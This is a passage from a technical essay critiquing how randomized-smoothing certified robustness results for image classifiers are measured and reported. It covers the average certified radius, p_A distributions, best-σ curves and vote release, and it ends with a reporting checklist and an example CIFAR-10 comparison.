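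At σ = 0.25, the surrogates' ACRs are between 0.383 and 0.390, compared with 0.435 for sampling. But the predicted radius is larger than the sampled one for 19% to 21% of the test images, by 27% to 33% on average. At σ = 0.5, it is larger for 20% to 23% of the images, by 27% to 37% on average. The ACRs don't show these overestimates because underestimates on other images more than cancel them.

Bhardwaj and colleagues compared the predicted and sampled radii only for images where both exceeded 0.25, but they report overestimates as a share of the whole test set, which makes overestimates look rarer than they are. Among the images they compared, between 34% and 46% had a predicted radius above the sampled one.

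Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that a radius above the sampled one may still be below the theoretical one, because sampling gives a deliberately low estimate. With 100,000 copies, however, the gap is small. At σ = 0.25, the overestimated images have an average sampled radius of about 0.53, and at that size sampling typically lowers the radius by less than 0.01. The overestimates exceed the sampled radius by an average of 0.12 to 0.14, so most of them are probably larger than the formula would allow even if p_A were known exactly. The network may still resist attacks at those distances, but this has not been proven.

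*RRISE* uses a similar surrogate but adds a calibration step. On a separate set of images, it measures how far the predicted probability of the top label exceeds a lower bound from real sampling. It then chooses an offset at least as large as this excess for all but a small share of the images, and subtracts it from every later prediction before computing a radius. Its certified accuracy stays within 0.84 percentage points of the certified accuracy from ordinary sampling.

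The offset also limits the radius. With an offset of 0.01, for example, even a predicted probability of 1 would give a radius of only 2.33σ.

The guarantee is still weaker than CERTIFY's, in which α limits the chance of a false certificate for each image separately. The calibrated radii are valid with a chosen probability over images drawn from the same source as the calibration set. This guarantee can hold even if the radii are wrong for nearly every image of some rare kind, and an attacker who picks the inputs could look for those images.

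## Reporting results so that others can compare them

Sun and colleagues propose two replacements for the average certified radius (ACR). If all methods use the same sample count N and failure probability α, they recommend the best-σ curve. If N or α varies, they recommend the distribution of p_A, measured once with a large N such as 100,000. For every level p, it gives the share of test images whose accuracy under noise is at least p. Readers can then calculate the certified accuracy for another N and α without running the network again. This helps people who can't run their classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of each image, for example because it runs on a small device.

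The paper and the conference poster call this distribution an ECDF (empirical cumulative distribution function). An ECDF usually gives the share of values at or below each level, but the rule for comparing models uses the share at or above it, so readers should check which of the two a plot shows.

### From the distribution of p_A to certified accuracy

The conversion takes a radius r, a noise level σ and the new N and α:

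1. Compute Φ(r/σ), the lower bound on p_A that an image needs at this radius.
2. Find the smallest number of correct votes k, out of N, for which the Clopper–Pearson lower bound reaches that value. If even N votes are too few, r is above the ceiling radius and the certified accuracy is zero.
3. Divide k by N to get the required vote share.
4. Read off the share of test images whose p_A is at least that high.

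Sun and colleagues work through a case with σ = 1, r = 0.5, N = 100 and α = 0.01. To certify an image, the lower bound on p_A must reach Φ(0.5), or 0.6915. With 80 correct votes out of 100 the bound is only 0.6908, so an image needs 81. For their training method, 31.6% of the CIFAR-10 test images have a p_A of at least 0.81, so the expected certified accuracy is 31.6%. With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, a vote share of about 0.70 would have been enough.

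This is an approximation, because it treats every image with a p_A of 0.81 or more as a success and every other image as a failure. With only 100 copies, images near the threshold pass or fail by chance. An image with a p_A of 0.75 gets at least 81 correct votes about 10% of the time, one with 0.81 about 56% of the time, and one with 0.85 about 89% of the time. The exact expected value adds up these chances over the n test images:

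expected certified accuracy = (1/n) Σ P(at least k correct votes out of N, given the image's p_A).

In this example, the errors on either side of the threshold nearly cancel, so the exact sum is only about 0.2 percentage points higher than the shortcut. The error grows near the ceiling. At radius 1.5, with the same settings, an image needs 99 of 100 votes. The shortcut counts only images with a p_A of at least 0.99, but an image with a p_A of 0.98 still passes 40% of the time. Judging by the published curve, the shortcut is about 1.5 percentage points too low at that radius.

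The conversion works only within one noise level. Accuracy under noise at σ = 0.5 can't be calculated from accuracy under noise at σ = 1.0, so a paper needs to report a separate distribution for each σ. The conversion also works only for the short radius formula, because the full formula also uses the runner-up class's share.

### From a published curve back to the distribution

Most papers report certified accuracy and not p_A, but readers can work backward from the certified accuracy curve. To find the share of images with a p_A of at least 0.81, they first compute the radius CERTIFY returns for an image with exactly 81% correct votes. With N = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the lower bound on p_A is 0.806 and the radius is 0.864σ. The share is the height of the published curve at that radius.

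At σ = 1.0, Sun and colleagues' table lists their method's certified accuracy as 33.9% at radius 0.75 and 31.1% at 1.0. Linear interpolation gives 32.6% at 0.864, one percentage point above the 31.6% in their worked example. The 31.6% may be a misprint or come from a different training run.

This table uses the two conversions to show how a published comparison at radius 0.5 and σ = 1.0 would look with fewer samples. The right-hand column is read from each method's curve at radius 0.864 instead of 0.5.

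| Method | N = 100,000, α = 0.001 (%) | N = 100, α = 0.01 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian training | 36.5 | 26.9 |
| Consistency | 37.8 | 32.0 |
| CAT-RS | 37.2 | 32.8 |
| Sun and colleagues | 36.5 | 32.6 |

Gaussian training ties with the method of Sun and colleagues at 100,000 copies but trails it by almost six points at 100, because more of its images have a p_A only slightly above the old requirement. Consistency drops from first place to third, although the top three are too close to rank reliably from straight-line readings. Someone planning to certify with 100 copies would want to know this before choosing a training method, but could learn it from the original table only if they knew how to extract it.

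The reverse conversion can't recover anything below a p_A of one half. Studying those images requires the votes themselves.

### The same curve on another axis

At fixed σ, N and α, the distribution of p_A doesn't help rank models beyond what the certified accuracy curve already shows. Each radius corresponds to one level of p_A, so the distribution above one half is the same curve with its horizontal axis relabelled. If two models' certified accuracy curves cross, their distributions of p_A cross too.

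The new axis changes how the curves look. Levels of p_A above 0.99 take up 39% of the radius axis but only the last 2% of an axis running from 0.5 to 1, so large radii are barely visible. At σ = 0.5, the method of Sun and colleagues has 35% more area under its curve than Gaussian training when the axis is the radius, which is the difference in ACR. When the axis is p_A, the areas are about 0.258 and 0.253, a lead of only 2%.

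Sun and colleagues count a model as better only if it has a higher share at every level of p_A from one half upwards, instead of averaging over the new axis. This rule rarely ranks one model above another. Their CIFAR-10 table compares seven methods at three noise levels, giving 63 pairs. By the printed scores, the rule ranks five pairs at σ = 0.25, one at σ = 0.5 and three at σ = 1.0. The other 54 are unranked, including every pair that involves Gaussian training. One of the nine rankings, which places their own method above CAT-RS at σ = 0.25, disappears if their method's score is averaged over three training runs.

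Reporting the distribution of p_A is useful mainly because readers can convert the results to another N or α. It does not solve the problem of crossing curves.

### The method built for the ACR wins on the best-σ curve

With the other replacement, the best-σ curve, the methods' curves also cross, but one method clearly leads on CIFAR-10. The middle column below shows the highest score among the other five methods (MACER, SmoothAdv, Consistency, SmoothMix and CAT-RS).

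| Radius r | Gaussian training (%) | Best of the other five (%) | Sun and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.3 | 78.7 (MACER) | 76.6 |
| 0.25 | 66.7 | 68.3 (MACER) | 69.1 |
| 0.5 | 50.0 | 58.8 (CAT-RS) | 59.3 |
| 0.75 | 34.0 | 48.2 (CAT-RS) | 48.3 |
| 1.0 | 23.8 | 38.5 (CAT-RS) | 38.9 |
| 1.25 | 18.2 | 32.7 (CAT-RS) | 34.1 |
| 1.5 | 13.1 | 27.1 (CAT-RS) | 29.0 |
| 1.75 | 9.2 | 22.0 (CAT-RS) | 23.1 |
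| 2.0 | 6.0 | 19.3 (CAT-RS) | 20.6 |
| 2.25 | 3.8 | 16.8 (CAT-RS) | 18.3 |
| 2.5 | 2.3 | 14.2 (CAT-RS) | 16.1 |

The method of Sun and colleagues leads at every listed radius from 0.25 to 2.5. They built it to exploit the average certified radius (ACR), but it also does best on the measure they recommend instead. Its leads up to radius 1.0 are less than a point and may be due to chance, but they are larger from 1.25 on.

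The choice of σ explains this. At radius zero, the method is 9.4 points below Gaussian training at σ = 0.5 and 9.5 points below at σ = 1.0. These losses don't appear on the best-σ curve because all its values up to radius 0.75 come from σ = 0.25. At that σ, the method is 4.7 points behind at radius zero but ahead at radius 0.25, and the two curves cross at a radius a little below 0.2.

For someone who faces attacks of a known size, I don't think the best-σ curve has the same bias as the ACR. They want as many images as possible certified at that radius, and this method certifies the most.

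That conclusion would therefore be wrong for anyone defending against a known threat. The table does weaken the claim that the ACR has badly misled the field. At each σ, this method has the highest ACR and CAT-RS the second highest, and they are in the same order on the best-σ curve at every listed radius from 0.5 up. *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, by three of the same authors, later uses the model built for the ACR as its "Strong Expert for Large" radii.

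The other objections to the ACR still hold. But Sun and colleagues don't present their replacements as final, and write that "new metrics which consider robustness more uniformly should be developed".

### Fixing a radius or stating the weights

When certified accuracy curves cross, ranking the methods requires deciding which radii matter. The simplest approach is to choose one radius, based on the threat, before looking at the results. Zargarbashi and colleagues argue that certifying an input comes down to a yes or no at a predefined radius, and their main ImageNet table uses only r = 0.14. A change of that size is about 36 steps on the 0–255 scale if it affects only one colour value.

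When results are reported at a single radius, it is easy to check the choice of σ. Their table uses σ = 0.5, but small radii usually favour less noise. For the Gaussian-trained ImageNet networks of Sun and colleagues, linear interpolation between the published scores gives a certified accuracy at r = 0.14 of about 62% with σ = 0.25 and 54% with σ = 0.5, so a result at σ = 0.25 would be useful to add.

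The share of certified inputs means little on its own, because some certificates are for wrong labels. In Zargarbashi and colleagues' table, ordinary smoothing certifies 70.06% of the images but has a certified accuracy of 56.08%, so about 14% of the images are certified for a wrong label. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) add that a certificate also doesn't show whether someone has already altered the input.

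If several radii matter, an author can state a weight for each and add up the weighted scores:

score = w₁C(r₁) + w₂C(r₂) + …, with weights that sum to 1.

C(r) is the certified accuracy at radius r. If each C(r) is weighted by the expected share of inputs with changes of size r, the weighted sum is a lower bound on the share of inputs that the smoothed classifier gets right. Suppose that attackers change some inputs by 0.5 and leave the rest unaltered. At σ = 0.25, the certified accuracy of Gaussian training is 4.7 points higher than that of Sun and colleagues' method at radius 0 and 9.3 points lower at radius 0.5. Gaussian training therefore has the higher score only if more than about two thirds of the inputs are unaltered. Publishing this break-even point is more useful than publishing one score, because readers can compare it with their own estimate of the share of unaltered inputs.

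One can also use the weights to choose σ for a single deployed model. With equal weights on radii 0 and 1.0, the method of Sun and colleagues scores 38.3% at σ = 0.25, 49.1% at σ = 0.5 and 36.6% at σ = 1.0. Averaging the two points on its best-σ curve gives 57.8%, which none of the three models reaches.

Weights are easy to abuse, since an author who picks them after seeing the results can usually find some that favour the new method. Papers should report them alongside the full curves and explain the choice.

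### What papers of 2025 and 2026 report

Recent papers mostly report certified accuracy at a few radii. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) reports it at a single radius, 0.25, and states σ, α and the sizes of both batches of noisy copies. The table shows its CIFAR-10 setup alongside those used for the main comparisons in four other papers.

| Paper | Figures reported | σ | N |
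|---|---|---|---|
| *Dual Randomized Smoothing* | Certified accuracy at 11 radii on CIFAR-10 | 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 | 10,000 |
| Lin and colleagues | Certified accuracy at 5 radii, time per image | 0.5 | 100,000 |
| *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* | Certified accuracy at 2 radii, median radius | 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 | 200 |
| Zargarbashi and colleagues | Certified share and certified accuracy at 1 radius, cost | 0.5 | 1,950 |
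| *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* | Certified accuracy at 1 radius | 0.25 | 10,000 |

None of these comparisons ranks methods by ACR or uses the distribution of p_A. A single distribution wouldn't be enough for Dual Randomized Smoothing, because each radius is the smaller of two, one for the choice of σ and one for the label.

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* still uses the ACR as one of two criteria and says that it indicates "overall robustness across the entire test set". The paper describes the ACR in words as the average radius of correctly classified inputs, but its formula follows the standard definition and divides by the size of the whole test set. Averaging over only the correctly classified inputs, as the wording suggests, can raise the score when a model misclassifies more inputs. These few papers can't show how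 common the ACR still is.

Replacing the mean with a median doesn't solve the problem. In the intrusion detection study, raising σ from 0.5 to 1.0 for one model increases the median radius from 0.762 to 0.958, while certified accuracy at radius 0.05 falls from 79% to 67%. On another dataset, the median radius at σ = 1.0 is 0.139, yet only 8% of inputs are correctly classified and certified at 0.05. If failures counted as zero, the median would be below 0.05, so the reported median must either include radii certified for wrong labels or leave out failures. The paper also gives the ceiling on the radius at σ = 0.25 as about 0.453, but the correct value is 0.456, which two of its medians reach.

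Lin and colleagues' results show why a paper should state where its votes come from. Their method runs the network once instead of running it on noisy copies, approximates how noise would affect the output, and draws 100,000 samples from that approximation. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, it reports certified accuracy of 85.4% at radius zero and 75.2% at radius 1.0 for a network trained without noise. Ordinary smoothing of such a network scores 8.4% and 0% at the same radii.

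A radius of 1.0 at this σ requires the correct label to win 97.7% of real noisy copies. Under direct sampling, it wins a majority on only 8.4% of the images. If both rows describe the same network, the approximation greatly overestimates the correct label's share for most images, and the radius formula doesn't justify the certificates. The error bound of Lin and colleagues assumes that the noise changes the network's output only slightly, which is unlikely for a network whose accuracy drops sharply under that noise. The table lists N = 100,000 for every method, although the number means something different in this row.

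Notation can mislead in the same way. Zargarbashi and colleagues use α for the share of future inputs on which their certificate, which takes less compute, may wrongly certify a changed prediction, so their α of 0.05 is not comparable with the usual 0.001.

### Releasing the votes

Most of these problems would be easy to fix if papers released the votes for each test image. A useful record contains the image's index and correct label, the label guessed from the first batch, and the number of votes for every label in the second batch. For 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, ten labels and three noise levels, that is 300,000 vote counts, or about two megabytes of text. A reader can use this file to compute the certified accuracy curve for another α or radius formula, the distribution of p_A, the accuracy on each class, and the standard error of a paired comparison.

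With saved vote counts, researchers can recompute certified accuracy without running the network again. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* studies classifiers that discard some noisy copies before voting. An initial analysis certified 829 of 2,000 images at radius 0.2 and none at 0.5. A better formula, applied to the same saved counts, certified 892 at radius 0.2 and 381 at 0.5. *RRISE* also recomputes its lower bounds in the final evaluation for the desired failure probability.

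The record must include discarded copies. In another experiment in the same study of feasible sets, a filter keeps only noisy copies on which the network is confident. Dividing the votes by the number of copies kept gives an apparent certified accuracy of 60.07% at radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, while dividing by all copies gives a valid 32.02%. Ordinary smoothing without the filter gives 39.17%, so the filter lowers certified accuracy, but the invalid calculation makes it seem to raise it greatly.

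Cullen and colleagues warn that certificates can help attackers by showing where altered inputs may succeed, and they want only trusted users to see them. This is a reason to be careful with certificates from a deployed system, but a weaker objection to releasing votes on public test images for a research model that anyone can download.

### A checklist

Authors can use this list when writing up results, and readers can use it to audit them.

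- State the distance measure, the pixel units and the radius of interest, with a reason for that radius.
- Print a curve for each σ, starting at radius zero and including a point just below the ceiling. Put a dash, not a zero, beyond the ceiling.
- With a best-σ curve, name the σ behind each point and give the same model's accuracy at radius zero.
- Give N, α, the size of the first batch, the radius formula and the type of lower bound. Say whether the votes come from the real network.
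- Count wrong labels and abstentions as failures in every average, median and percentage.
- Show the constant-classifier floor.
- Give the number of test images and how they were chosen, and compare methods on the same images.
- Train each method several times with settings fixed in advance, and give the baseline as many noisy copies per image and as much training.
- If you report the ACR or another average, state its weights and print it beside the curves.
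- Release the votes for each image.

### A model report on two methods

The following example compares Gaussian training with the method of Sun and colleagues on CIFAR-10. Both use a ResNet-110 and four noisy copies of each training image. CERTIFY runs on 10,000 test images with N = 100,000, α = 0.001 and the short radius formula. The ceilings are 0.95, 1.91 and 3.81, and a constant classifier sets a floor of 10% up to each ceiling. Scores are certified accuracies in percent.

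| Radius r | Gaussian, σ = 0.25 | Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | Gaussian, σ = 1.0 | Sun, σ = 0.25 | Sun, σ = 0.5 | Sun, σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.3 | 68.7 | 51.5 | 76.4 | 59.0 | 41.7 |
| 0.25 | 66.7 | 57.6 | 44.1 | 68.6 | 54.4 | 39.2 |
| 0.5 | 50.0 | 45.7 | 36.5 | 58.9 | 49.4 | 36.5 |
| 0.75 | 32.4 | 34.0 | 29.4 | 48.2 | 44.3 | 33.7 |
| 1.0 | – | 23.7 | 23.8 | – | 39.1 | 31.0 |
| 1.25 | – | 15.9 | 18.2 | – | 34.1 | 28.3 |
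| 1.5 | – | 9.4 | 13.1 | – | 28.9 | 25.6 |
| 1.75 | – | 4.8 | 9.2 | – | 22.8 | 23.2 |
| 2.0 | – | – | 6.0 | – | – | 20.7 |
| 2.25 | – | – | 3.8 | – | – | 18.4 |
| 2.5 | – | – | 2.3 | – | – | 16.1 |

The Gaussian columns come from one training run. The other columns are means of three runs, with standard deviations between 0.05 and 0.44 points. The choice of test images adds a standard error of at most 0.5 points to each score. Sun and colleagues have released their code, models and p_A plot data.

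Neither method is better at every radius. For unaltered images, Gaussian training at σ = 0.25 is best by 4.9 points. At radii from 0.25 to 0.75, the other method at σ = 0.25 certifies more images, leading by 8.9 points at radius 0.5. Its σ = 0.5 model is best from 1.0 to 1.5, and its σ = 1.0 model is best from 1.75 on.
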